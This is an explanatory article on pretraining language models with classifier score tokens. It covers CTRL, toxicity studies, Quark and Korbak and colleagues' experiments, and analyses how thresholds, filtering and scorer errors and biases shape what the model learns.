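# Training language models on text tagged with classifier scores

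## What does it mean to condition a language model on a classifier's score?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Conditioning the model on a classifier's score means adding a mark to that text to record how the classifier, a program that rates text automatically, scored the passage that follows. Developers add these marks to the training text before training, so the model learns what highly rated and poorly rated passages look like. To generate text later, they put the mark for a high rating first and let the model continue from there.

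### Imitating the web

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, a paper on an early controllable language model, set out the usual arithmetic. The probability of a text x with n tokens is a product with one factor per token:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to give more probability to the tokens that actually came next. The loss, which training reduces, is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities over the data. To generate text, the developer draws a token from the predicted distribution, appends it and repeats. In an example from Keskar and colleagues, a well-trained model asked for the capital of Australia puts most of its probability on Canberra but leaves some on Melbourne, Sydney and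 Perth.

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of this process, and most of its text comes from the web. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) complain that developers now leave alignment and control to the last 1% of training tokens, or to interventions at inference, when the finished model generates text.

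The training loss gives a token in an insulting comment the same weight as a token in an encyclopedia, regardless of the quality of the text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) write that models therefore pick up falsehoods, offensive comments, personal details of living people and buggy code. Models can repeat some of this text word for word, including email addresses and social security numbers. A programmer who pastes in sloppy code and wants good code back will probably get more sloppy code, because that is what tends to follow sloppy code in the training data. Fine-tuning can suppress some of this behavior, but Korbak and colleagues point to evidence that large models are quite resistant to forgetting their training data, and become more so as they grow.

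### Scorers

People can't read trillions of tokens and mark the bad parts, so a scorer marks them instead. A scorer is any classifier, reward model or rule that assigns a score to a piece of training text. A reward model is a model trained to predict which texts people would prefer.

One kind is a learned classifier. For abusive language, Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify, a small neural network trained on online comments labeled for toxicity. It returns the probability that a text is toxic, meaning roughly rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion.

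For Python code, the same team used a fixed rule rather than a learned classifier. They ran pycodestyle, which checks code against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, and used the negative of the number of violations per character as the score. A rule like this makes few mistakes about what it checks, but it checks very little, and code that fully complies with PEP 8 can still compute the wrong answer. Their detector for personal data combined fixed patterns for things like phone numbers and credit card numbers with a learned component for names of people and places.

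A third kind uses one language model to grade text for another. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a 15-trillion-token collection of web text, gives the best-known example. The researchers had Llama 3 70B, a large model from Meta, grade 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge because it might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages. Running Llama over the whole collection would have been too expensive, so they trained a much smaller model to copy its grades. Running the smaller model over the collection still took 6,000 hours of GPU time. On pages held back from training, it picked out those Llama had graded 3 or higher with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed pages and false alarms) of 82%. This score measures how well the small model agrees with Llama, not whether a teacher would agree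 with either.

### Tagging three sentences

Suppose a training document has three sentences, and a scorer rates civility from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most civil. The sentences and scores in this example are invented.

The developer first splits the document into pieces, in this case sentences, and runs the scorer on each. The developer then uses a threshold to give each sentence one of two score tokens, written below as GOOD and BAD. With the threshold at 0.90, a sentence that scores 0.90 or more gets GOOD and any other sentence gets BAD.

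| Sentence | Score | Score token |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery opens at seven. | 0.98 | GOOD |
| Only an idiot would queue there. | 0.07 | BAD |
| The rye bread sells out by nine. | 0.96 | GOOD |

The developer then puts each token in front of its sentence and joins everything up again. The model trains on this string:

> GOOD The bakery opens at seven. BAD Only an idiot would queue there. GOOD The rye bread sells out by nine.

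Training then proceeds as usual, with the same model design and the same loss, the negative log-probability of the next token. The model learns to use the score tokens because they help it predict. Words like "idiot" are more likely after BAD, so a model that learns this gets a lower loss. Castillo and colleagues explain the effect with an imagined corpus of Wikipedia and Reddit text. An ordinary model has to infer the source from the preceding words, and a few Reddit-like sentences can put it into a "Reddit mode". A model that receives the source as an input doesn't have to infer it.

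At inference the developer supplies the good token, followed by whatever text the model should continue:

> GOOD The bakery on the corner

The training text has a score token at every sentence boundary, so after finishing a sentence the model predicts another score token, which may be BAD. If it is, the next sentence will resemble those that followed BAD in training. Korbak and colleagues therefore set the probability of BAD to zero at every sampling step. For abuse and personal data, they also blocked the good token, so the only score token was the one at the very start. For code, they let the model write a good token before each new line and deleted those tokens afterwards.

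They also left a random 1% of sentences without a token, which slightly improved the model's general ability and barely worsened its behaviour. They guess this helped because text without score tokens would otherwise be unlike anything in the model's training data.

### Design choices

One of several choices in this example is how much text each tag covers. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging by sentence or line worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. In the bakery text, for example, a single label would have covered two harmless sentences and an insult. But scoring each sentence separately misses context. Whether a line of Python breaks PEP 8 can depend on the lines above it, and many sentences are abusive only as a reply to something. Other properties are better scored over a whole document. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language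 model grade each document on qualities such as expertise, educational value and density of facts, which are hard to judge from a single sentence.

The number of values also matters. A single threshold discards most of the information in the score. Sentences at 0.89 and 0.02 both get the bad token, so it covers both mildly brusque and vile text. The position of the threshold therefore matters too. For personal data and code style, Korbak and colleagues set it so that one detected violation was enough to give a sentence or line the bad token. For finer control, developers can divide the range of scores into several bins and give each its own token. Cui and colleagues used five, from low to high. More bins mean fewer training examples in each, and the top bin, which is the one people will ask for, may have the fewest. Castillo and colleagues used a much larger vocabulary of 844 features of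 the upcoming text. Developers can mark some features as present and others as absent, and leave out the rest. Castillo and colleagues fed these features in through a separate part of the network that the running text cannot alter, so their method is not quite the simple one of putting a token in front.

A developer can write the tag as a special token, as plain words or as a number. A special token is a new entry in the model's vocabulary that gets its meaning only through training. It is hard to confuse with ordinary text, and a developer can block it cleanly. Cui and colleagues instead wrote their five labels as plain words, which left the vocabulary unchanged. In another version, they replaced the label with a critique of one or two sentences. Writing the score as a number is convenient, but it lets a user enter a number that no training document carried.

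The last choice is whether the loss covers the score token itself. In Keskar and colleagues' formula, the model predicts the text given the label, but not the label. Korbak and colleagues treated the score tokens as part of the text, so their model also learned to predict the next sentence's score from the preceding text. Cui and colleagues did the same in pretraining, but not in fine-tuning. A model trained to predict the token can produce it unprompted, so the token has to be blocked during generation. The prediction can also be useful. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a warning tag only into potentially harmful passages. When generating text, they steered towards continuations after which the model gave the tag a low probability, using that probability as a measure of potential harm.

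### Tagging compared with filtering

The common alternative is filtering, which uses the same kind of scorer but deletes low-scoring text instead of labelling it. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports dropping every page that scored below 3 for educational value, which left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, and a model trained on the remainder did clearly better on tests of knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content out of the pretraining text and scrubbing sensitive personal data from it. But a low-scoring page may hold things a model ought to know. Maini and colleagues give the example of a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, a piece of history that a safety filter might well remove. (They had a language model rewrite such pages instead.) In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford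 (2026) tried to strip a model of medical knowledge by removing single tokens instead of whole documents, and lost less of everything else. Tagging keeps all the text, so the model still learns grammar and facts from sentences like the insult about the queue, while the label keeps them apart from the text the developer wants. This makes tagging unsuitable for anyone who, like Rathi and Radford, wants the model not to know something, because a model trained with score tokens has also practised low-scoring text and relies on the token in front to keep it from producing more.

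### Outer alignment

In AI safety, outer alignment is the question of whether a model that perfectly met its training objective would behave as people want. Plain pretraining on web text fails this test because a perfect imitator of the web would produce insults about as often as they appear there. More data or computing power would not help, because the problem is the objective itself. Score tokens change the objective so that, after the good token, a perfect learner would produce the kind of text that the scorer rated highly. Whether that is what people wanted depends on how well the score tracks the property the developers intended it to measure, such as whether text is free of abuse or whether a page really teaches something.

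A model trained on scores for educational value might learn to write educational text, or it might learn to sound like Wikipedia, and a developer who asks for a high score would find it hard to tell which. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average score from the FineWeb educational scorer rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Some of that rise may be deserved, since a tidier page may teach a little better. But when human annotators graded 100 documents by the same criteria that the language model had used, their grades were 0.77 points lower on average. Those documents were ones whose scores had jumped most after rewording, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

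The other question concerns scores that the model has rarely or never met in training. A top grade that almost no document received is one example, and a number outside the scale is another. The problem can also arise with only two tokens, both of them common. Suppose a user of the bakery model types the start of an insult, and the system dutifully puts the good token in front:

> GOOD Only an idiot would

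A prompt can pair the score token for civil text with the opening words of an abusive sentence. The token makes a civil continuation more likely, while the opening words make an abusive one more likely. In training, sentences with such openings came after BAD, so the training data contain almost no examples of how to finish one that follows the token for civil text.

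## How did control codes turn into score tokens?

In 2019 the labels in front of training text mostly recorded where the text came from. Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce Research trained CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model, on 140 GB of text tagged with about 50 control codes, which name a text's source, topic or style. The team didn't need annotators because the information came with the text. English Wikipedia got the code Wikipedia, out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg got Books, and Amazon customer reviews got Reviews. Most of the other codes stood for subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, such as Legal for r/legaladvice, Diet for r/keto and Horror for r/nosleep. For other web pages the label was the page's address, an idea that later researchers developed much more fully.

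The team cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the source code at the start of each one, so every part of a long book carried its label. When prompted with "A knife", the trained model wrote a story about a screaming woman and a weeping spider under the Horror code, and praised a good kitchen tool under the Reviews code.

### Star ratings

The Reviews code could be followed by the word "Rating" and the number of stars the customer had given, from 1.0 to 5.0. With a rating of 5.0, the model generated a review praising a hair product that leaves curls soft but not greasy, and with 1.0 it generated a complaint about a flimsy case bought for a daughter.

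The star rating was already close to a score token, because its values had an order and a user could ask for the top one. But the score came from a person who was rating the product instead of the text, so asking for five stars produced enthusiastic text, not necessarily good writing. The label was also hard to get wrong, because the customer who chose the stars wrote the review to explain them. The Reddit posts came with karma, a tally of readers' votes that would have been a score for the text itself, but the codes that Keskar and colleagues list for these posts mark only the source, the title and the body.

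### Tracing a text to its source

Because each source had its own code, Keskar and colleagues could also run the model in reverse. They took a passage x, put each code c in front of it in turn, and read off how probable the model made the passage. Bayes' rule turns those numbers into a ranking of sources:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and p(c) is the probability of the source before anyone looks at the passage. If a passage is ten times as probable after Legal as after Horror, and the two codes have equal starting probabilities, the odds are ten to one in favour of Legal. Setting p(c) to each source's share of the training data favoured the big sources too much, so the team gave every source the same starting probability. The method then attributed the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet to Project Gutenberg, and a complaint about a landlord suing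 for unpaid rent to r/legaladvice.

The ranking was sensitive to punctuation. The top source for "Global warming is a lie" was r/unpopularopinion with a full stop at the end and r/eli5, a forum for simple explanations, without one. Keskar and colleagues warned readers not to treat the ranking as a measure of truth, since it only reflects which sources contain similar language. With score tokens in place of source codes, the same calculation would estimate the score the classifier would give the passage, whether or not that score was right.

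### A classifier's verdict as the label

Tagging text with a classifier's output instead of its source took little technical work, and some researchers had done it before CTRL. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 system by Niu and Bansal that learned to give more or less polite replies from a politeness classifier's scores. In the autumn of 2020, two teams tried the idea on abusive language.

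Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, tested this kind of tagging as one of several ways to make a model less toxic. They scored text with Perspective API, a Google service that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. They took the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already pretrained, and trained it further on a random sample of about 150,000 web documents, each with a token in front marking it as toxic or non-toxic. To test the model, they put the non-toxic token in front of 100,000 sentence openings from the web and had the model continue each one 25 times. The table shows the chance that Perspective scored at least one of the 25 continuations at 0.5 or more.

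| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-2, trained further with toxicity tokens | 26% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-2, trained further on the least toxic documents | 9% | 23% | 59% |

The tokens barely helped, and filtering did much better, but the comparison favored filtering. The filtered documents were the least toxic 2% of a large web collection, whereas the tagged documents were a random sample of it. Only 2.1% of that collection has a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. If Gehman and colleagues also used 0.5 as the threshold for their tags, only about 3,000 of the 150,000 tagged documents carried the toxic token. The non-toxic token then preceded nearly every document, so it gave the model almost no information about the text that followed.

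They also tested CTRL with its own codes. With no prompt, its output was clearly less toxic under the Wikipedia code than under the code for web pages. The difference was smaller when the model was given half a harmless sentence to continue, with 44% under the Wikipedia code and 50% under the web-page code.

Xu and colleagues, at Facebook, got a much larger effect in a chatbot. They ran a safety classifier over the replies in a huge set of Reddit conversations and put a Safe or Unsafe token before each reply that the model had to learn. They trained a 400-million-parameter model this way from scratch, then asked it for safe replies to new Reddit conversations. An older safety classifier flagged 6.1% of them, compared with 16.1% for a model trained without the tokens. When they asked for unsafe replies, it flagged 74.4%. It also flagged 16.5% of the replies that people had written on Reddit,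 so the model without tokens produced flagged replies about as often as people did.

Filtering gave almost the same result here. Xu and colleagues removed every exchange that their classifier flagged, which was 30% of the training data, and trained another model of the same size on the rest. The older classifier flagged 5.8% of this model's replies. The tokens probably did better than in Gehman and colleagues' test because Reddit supplied plenty of examples of both kinds.

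The result was weaker when Xu and colleagues added the tokens only in fine-tuning, to a finished chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. The share of flagged replies fell from 10.0% to 8.0%. Perhaps fine-tuning came too late to change much. The Unsafe token may also have had few examples, because crowdworkers told to avoid toxic language wrote some of the conversations normally used to fine-tune this chatbot. A cruder label worked better on the same chatbot. The team tagged each reply by whether it contained gendered words from a fixed list, then asked for replies with none, and the share of flagged replies fell to 5.3%.

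All of these figures come from automatic classifiers, and Xu and colleagues didn't show replies from the Safe token to human judges. They did show judges replies from Calm, one of a set of style tokens whose labels also came from a classifier. On ordinary Reddit conversations, Calm cut the share of flagged replies from 16.1% to 3.8%, which was better than Safe. On 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, the human judges found 60.0% of the Calm replies acceptable, against 62.2% for a model of the same size with no style token. These conversations were harder, and people rather than a classifier judged the replies, so it isn't clear which change made the benefit disappear. Xu and colleagues called their results on control tokens inconclusive.

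### Quark and relative scores

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used a ranking instead of a fixed threshold, and text from the model itself instead of text from the web. Quark is a fine-tuning method. It takes learned codes from CTRL, and from Decision Transformer, a reinforcement-learning method, it takes the idea of telling a model in advance how much reward to aim for. For toxicity, the reward was Perspective's score, running from 0 for toxic to 1 for non-toxic. After a first batch of samples from the original model, Quark repeats a loop:

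1. Sort all the samples so far by reward and cut the list into five equal groups, each with its own token.
2. Train the model on samples from all five groups, with the group's token in front.
3. Put the token for the best group in front of the training prompts, let the model continue them, score the results and add them to the samples.

For a prompt x and a continuation y from the group with token r, the training step raises this quantity:

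log p(y | x, r) − β · Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p)

The first term is the usual log-probability of the text, given the token. The second is a penalty for differing from the original model p₀. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when the two models predict the next token identically and grows as their predictions differ more. The sum runs over the tokens of the continuation, and β, normally 0.05, sets the size of the penalty.

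Equal groups gave every token the same number of examples, so no token could be as rare as the toxic token probably was in Gehman and colleagues' data. But equal groups also made the tokens relative, because the top token meant the best fifth of the samples that existed at that point, and all five groups became less toxic as training went on.

Lu and colleagues tested Quark on a larger version of GPT-2 with 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52.0% to 3.5%. With PPO, a leading reinforcement-learning method at the time, it fell to 4.4%. Quark's text stayed about as fluent as before, as measured by how well a bigger model could predict it.

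Human raters saw a smaller difference between Quark and GPT-2. Comparing pairs of texts, they picked Quark's as less toxic 21% of the time and GPT-2's 7%. The difference was probably smaller partly because most single continuations are harmless whichever model wrote them, while the automatic test counts the worst of 25. When the raters compared Quark with PPO, they picked each method's text as less toxic 12% of the time, so they didn't confirm the small advantage that Perspective had measured.

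Quark also gave a cleaner comparison between tagging and filtering than the 2020 work. When Lu and colleagues trained on the top group alone, the chance of a toxic continuation dropped further, from 3.5% to 1.4%. But the text became much less fluent, and a measure of how varied its word pairs were fell from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect that the model overfitted, or learned the top samples too closely. The low-scoring samples seem to have kept the output varied.

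### PaLM 2

In 2023 Google used control tokens to deal with toxicity in PaLM 2, a large commercial model, and used Perspective to identify the toxic text. Outsiders can't learn much from this example. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open pretraining dataset of three trillion tokens, also reviews what companies disclose about their own data. It notes that Google's report leaves out the threshold and the unit of text that Perspective scored, and gives too little detail about the tokens. Korbak and colleagues' experiments, also from 2023, are much better documented.

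Control tokens have since moved away from scores as well. *MOSAIC* (2026) freezes the language model and trains only added vectors, fewer than ten for each category of safety rule. A developer can insert these vectors or leave them out.

### What a judged label costs

A control code that names a text's source, such as Legal for posts from r/legaladvice, is nearly always correct, but it can mislead people who read it as a label for the topic. When Xu and colleagues used subreddits to train a topic detector, they noted that not every message in a religious forum is about religion, and that people also discuss religion elsewhere.

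Toxicity scores can be wrong. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's toxicity classifications with their own and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents, but only 80% on 100 texts generated by GPT-2. The lower agreement is a concern for methods like Quark, which learn from scores on generated text.

Scattered mistakes mostly blur the difference between the good token and the bad token. Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse because the model can learn the pattern. Gehman and colleagues cite research showing that toxicity detectors overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English. If a developer tags a corpus with such a detector, harmless sentences by gay men get the bad token too often, and the model learns that these sentences are less likely after the good token. A developer who then asks for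 civil text gets text in which gay men seldom talk about themselves, even though the training worked. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit Perspective's biases.

Judged labels also make the finished model harder to check. Gehman and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both used Perspective to label the training text and to grade the output. If Perspective misses some kind of abuse, text containing it gets the good token during training, and output containing it gets a clean grade. Lu and colleagues also used human raters, which gave them some protection against this. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), the researchers screened generated text with a separate classifier so that Perspective didn't both select the text and grade it. A separate classifier only helps if it makes different mistakes. Xu and colleagues raised this problem for chatbots with a built-in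 safety classifier. The measured safety of these chatbots depends heavily on how similar the built-in classifier is to the one used for grading, and Xu and colleagues recommended relying on human judges alone in those cases.

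## What does a score-conditioned model learn if training works perfectly?

When a model trained with score tokens produces the wrong kind of text, either it failed to learn from its data or the data itself was wrong for the purpose. To isolate the second cause, suppose training works perfectly, with unlimited text and a model big enough to fit it. For each token, the model then learns exactly the distribution of text that was tagged with that token based on the scorer's output.

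### Deriving the target

Write p(x | c) for how often a text x occurs among all the texts that carry score token c, and q(x | c) for the probability the model gives it. Averaged over those texts, the loss splits into two parts:

average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the texts are, and no model can reduce it. The second part, the KL divergence that Quark used as a penalty, is zero only when the model matches the data. A perfectly trained model therefore gives each text exactly the probability p(x | c), and Bayes' rule breaks that probability down:

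p(x | c) = p(c | x) · p(x) / p(c)

On the right, p(x) is how common the text is in the whole corpus, p(c | x) is the chance that the scorer gives this text the token c, and p(c) is the share of the corpus tagged with c. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats conditional training as a Bayesian update of this kind, with web text as the prior and the score as the evidence.

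The corpus determines p(x), the scorer determines p(c | x), and together they determine p(c), so the formula doesn't depend on the property a team intends to train for. Two teams that tag the same corpus with the same scorer will get the same model, even if one wants politeness and the other wants to avoid hate speech.

### Thresholds and bins

With a single threshold, and a scorer that always gives the same text the same score, p(good | x) is 1 for text that passes and 0 for text that fails. The target under the good token is then the corpus with the failing text taken out:

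p(x | good) = p(x) / p(good) if x passes, and 0 if it fails

The probability of all passing text is multiplied by the same factor, so its relative proportions don't change. Korbak gives the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Replies with a curse word get probability zero, and the other replies stay as likely relative to each other as before.

A perfectly trained model given the good token writes typical passing text, which may only just pass. With a threshold of 0.90, sentences that score 0.90 and 0.99 get the same boost. If most passing text scores close to 0.90, so will most of the output.

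Raising the threshold changes both targets by moving the good token's lowest-scoring text to the bad token, whose text becomes milder on average. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.00056 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold that strict, many harmless sentences probably got the bad token.

With several bins, the target for each token is the part of the corpus whose scores fall in that bin. A top bin that starts at 0.90 has the same target as a good token with a threshold of 0.90, no matter how the developer divides the lower scores. Moving the boundary between two bins changes only the targets for those two bins.

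Each target also includes whatever else is common in that bin. In one of the code collections that Cui and colleagues tagged, the top bin held about 3.5% of the text, much of it formulaic and narrow in style. When given the top label, their model wrote solutions to a set of short Python exercises that averaged 1,474 characters, compared with 915 under the second-lowest label. Import errors, mostly from libraries that the test environment lacked, caused 11.7% of attempts to fail under the top label and 4.1% under the second-lowest. Cui and colleagues attribute the disappointing results on code to the makeup of the top bin.

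A developer can also avoid a threshold by drawing the token at random, with the score as the probability of the good token. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses this scheme for rewards between 0 and 1. The target then weights each text by its score, so a text that scores 0.99 counts slightly more than one that scores 0.90. But an insult that scores 0.07 still gets the good token 7% of the time.

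Russo finds that a threshold can do much better than this until it gets too high. He simulated 100 slot machines. Of these, 99 paid 0.5 on average, usually close to 0 or 1, and one reliably paid about 0.9. A moderately high threshold picked out the reliable machine, but a very high one favoured the erratic machines because they more often paid almost 1, and the average payout fell below that of random play. The same problem can occur with text scores if they depend partly on luck.

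### A million sentences

As a made-up example, suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 sentences, 20,000 of them abusive, and the scorer passes 10% of the abusive sentences and 95% of the rest.

| | In the corpus | Good token | Bad token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 20,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Harmless | 980,000 | 931,000 | 49,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 933,000 | 67,000 |

A perfectly trained model given the good token writes an abusive sentence 0.21% of the time (2,000 out of 933,000), down from 2% for a model trained without tokens. The bad token marks abuse poorly, since 73% of the sentences that carry it are harmless.

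If the developers check the output with the same scorer, they will find no abuse, though about one sentence in 470 is abusive. Korbak and colleagues graded their models' output this way, so this kind of failure wouldn't show up in their misalignment scores.

Likewise, for any group of sentences, the share under the good token divided by the share in the corpus equals the group's pass rate divided by the overall pass rate. For abuse, that ratio is 10% divided by 93.3%, so its share under the good token is about a ninth of its share in the corpus.

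Suppose that 49,000 of the harmless sentences are in a minority dialect and the scorer flags 30% of them. (The same number appears in the table by coincidence.) To keep the pass rate for all harmless sentences at 95%, the scorer must flag only 3.7% of the others. Of the dialect sentences, 34,300 get the good token, so the dialect's share of the text falls from 4.9% in the corpus to 3.7% under the good token. Given that token, the model writes a quarter less of the dialect, which is an unintended effect. Under the bad token, the dialect's share rises to 22%, because the 14,700 flagged dialect sentences are nearly as numerous as the 18,000 abusive ones.

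A stricter threshold could make this worse while reducing abuse. Suppose it passes 2% of the abusive sentences, 60% of the harmless ones and 10% of those in the dialect. Abuse under the good token drops to 0.07%, a third of what it was. The dialect drops to 0.8%, less than a quarter of what it was. A developer who tracks only abuse would conclude that the stricter threshold is better.

### Random and systematic errors

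The 2,000 abusive sentences that pass could be a random sample of the abuse, or they could have something in common. Either way, 0.21% of the sentences under the good token are abusive, but what the model learns differs between the two cases.

Take the random case first. The scorer passes any abusive sentence with probability 0.10 and any harmless one with probability 0.95, whatever the wording. *GANs for learning from very high class conditional noisy labels* (2020) gives a general formula for errors like these. (GANs, or generative adversarial networks, are a family of models used mostly for images.) If η(x) is the probability that a text is harmless, ρ₊ the chance that the scorer flags harmless text, and ρ₋ the chance that it passes abusive text, then:

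p(good | x) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) · η(x) + ρ₋

In the example this comes to 0.85 · η(x) + 0.10, so the chance of the good token runs from 0.10 to 0.95 instead of from 0 to 1. This chance depends on the sentence only through η(x), so harmless sentences keep their proportions relative to one another, and every kind of abuse becomes rarer by the same factor. The only harm from the error is that it makes the two tokens less distinct.

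More data won't remove a random error, though. *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (2018) points out that a standard generator trained on randomly corrupted labels learns, at best, the distribution that matches those corrupted labels. To learn the true distribution, *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) adds a model of the label errors. In the million sentences, text under the good token is 99.79% harmless and 0.21% abusive, and text under the bad token is 73% harmless and 27% abusive. Both are mixtures of the same harmless and abusive text, so someone who knew the error rates could work out the distribution of each kind separately. But error rates are hard to estimate, as *GANs for learning from very high class conditional noisy labels* notes.

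Systematic errors rule out this repair because the harmless and harmful text are no longer the same under both tokens. The harmless text under the bad token, for instance, contains far more of the dialect than the harmless text under the good token.

Suppose instead that the 2,000 abusive sentences that pass are all sarcastic and contain no rude words, and that the scorer catches all other abuse. Crude insults then vanish from the output. Sarcastic abuse rises slightly, from 0.20% of the corpus to 0.21% of the text under the good token, because it gets the same boost as all other passing text. The wording shows which abuse will pass, so the model learns to write only that kind. Text in the dialect also becomes rarer, because the model can recognise it too.

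If a scorer always gives the same text the same score, none of its errors are strictly random, and a perfect model would learn them all. A real model can learn only errors that follow a pattern simple enough to pick up from the available data. If the scorer misses all sarcasm, for example, the model can learn that quickly, but errors on strange word combinations that hardly ever recur will be noise to it. Bigger models with more data will probably learn some of these rarer errors too, and so copy the scorer more faithfully.

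### Tagging and filtering have the same target

Under the good token, the model's target is the corpus with the failing text removed. A developer who filters with the same scorer and threshold trains on exactly that text, so a perfect model trained on the filtered corpus matches a perfect tagged model under the good token. It also writes abuse 0.21% of the time and uses the dialect for 3.7% of its sentences. Sampling from an ordinary model and resampling whenever the scorer flags the output gives the same result. In reinforcement learning, Russo treats conditioning on success and imitating only the successful examples as the same thing.

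Real tagged and filtered models differ, partly because training text is limited. Under the good token, a tagged model can still use what it learned from the failing text, which a filtered model never sees, because the same parameters handle both kinds. Filtering the million sentences removes only 6.7% of the data, which hardly matters, but the FineWeb filter for educational value removed more than 90%.

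Cui and colleagues measured how much the lower-scoring text helps. They continued training a 7.5-billion-parameter model on mathematical text from the top bin, the top two bins or the top three. All the text kept its labels, but the runs included different amounts of lower-scoring text. Using more bins gave better scores on two sets of maths problems, and the advantage grew with longer training. The model trained on the top bin alone eventually got worse, after about 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They think it overfitted after using up the small amount of text in that bin. This problem would disappear with unlimited top-scoring text.

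Tagging has a cost that filtering doesn't, because the model has to learn to use the token. Castillo and colleagues work out how much there is to gain. The lowest loss a model can reach falls by the information that the label adds to what the preceding text already reveals:

H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F) = I(Y; F | C)

Here Y is the upcoming text, C the text before it and F the label. In the million sentences, if each one stands alone, the score token gives only about 0.35 bits of information per sentence, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. After a paragraph of insults, the token may add almost nothing because the next sentence's score is easy to guess, so training does little to make the model use it. Castillo and colleagues spliced their training text to make the preceding words less informative, so that the model would rely more on the labels.

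A low loss doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Russo proves a bound that becomes simple for text, where the model chooses every token and nothing else intervenes. Let Δ be the model's loss on passing texts, minus the lowest loss possible, added up over a whole passage and measured with natural logarithms. Then:

share of output that fails the scorer ≤ √(Δ / 2)

If Δ is 0.02, at most 10% of the output fails. If Δ is 2, the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. A 100-token passage reaches 2 with an excess loss of 0.02 per token, so a model with nearly perfect per-token loss can still have no useful guarantee. Even a strong guarantee would apply only to how the scorer rates the output, so abuse that the scorer misses would count as a success.

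For the tagged model to match a filtered one, the tag and the filter must also cover the same stretch of text. Korbak and colleagues tagged single sentences or lines but filtered whole documents by their average score, then repeated the remaining documents to fill the same training budget. Their two models would have learned different distributions even with perfect training.

Suppose a filter keeps only documents in which every sentence passes. "My neighbour is a nightmare" might pass on its own, but if people usually follow it with an insult, most documents that open this way fail. A model trained on the filtered documents will rarely write that opening. A model trained with sentence tags, when conditioned on passing tags, writes it as often as it occurs among passing openings, then follows it with a civil second sentence.

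Sentence tags also keep the insults in the documents. When someone insults a stranger online and the next person replies calmly, the reply gets the good token and the insult stays in the text before it. This trains the tagged model to write a civil sentence after an abusive one. The filter removes the whole document, so the filtered model gets no such training from it.

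## What did pretraining with preference-score tokens achieve?

Tagging and filtering have the same target in theory, so only training runs can show which works better. In early 2023, Korbak and colleagues trained small language models from scratch with score tokens, filtering and three other methods that use a score, and compared them all with standard training.

### The setup

Each model used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens. That is about the most efficient amount of data for a model of this size, but both the model and the dataset were small even at the time. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

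The models had three tasks: to avoid toxic text, to avoid personal information, and to write Python that follows the PEP 8 style guide. For the first two, the team sampled 1.95 million documents from the Pile, an open collection of training text. For the third, they used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub. They scored the text with the tools described earlier, using Detoxify for toxicity, a detector that counts items of personal data per character, and the PEP 8 checker for code.

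For conditional training, the team put a good or bad token before all but a random 1% of sentences or lines and blocked the bad token during generation. When a reader asked how the model behaved under the bad token, the team replied that it tended to write toxic text, but not always, because only about the safest 5% of sentences had the good token. This figure probably applies only to toxicity, because in the other two tasks any sentence or line without a detected violation got the good token, and that must be far more than 5% of them.

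With a split like this, the formula in the last section implies that the good token can make a text up to 20 times as likely as it is in the corpus, while the bad token can make it at most about 5% more likely. A model given the bad token therefore writes something close to ordinary web text.

### The other methods

The team filtered whole documents by average score and later said they had kept the best-scoring 25%, so the model trained on the same text four times. A filter as strict as the toxicity tag would have kept 5%, and the model would have trained on it 20 times. Score tokens let a developer set a very high standard without running out of text.

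Unlikelihood training treats passing sentences in the usual way, but for a failing sentence it raises this quantity:

α · Σ log(1 − p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁))

The sum runs over the tokens of the sentence and grows as the model gives each of them less probability, so the model learns to avoid the sentence. But an insult also contains many ordinary words, and this method makes those less likely too. The constant α sets how strongly the method lowers these probabilities. The team used 1 for toxicity and personal information, and only 0.01 for Python style.

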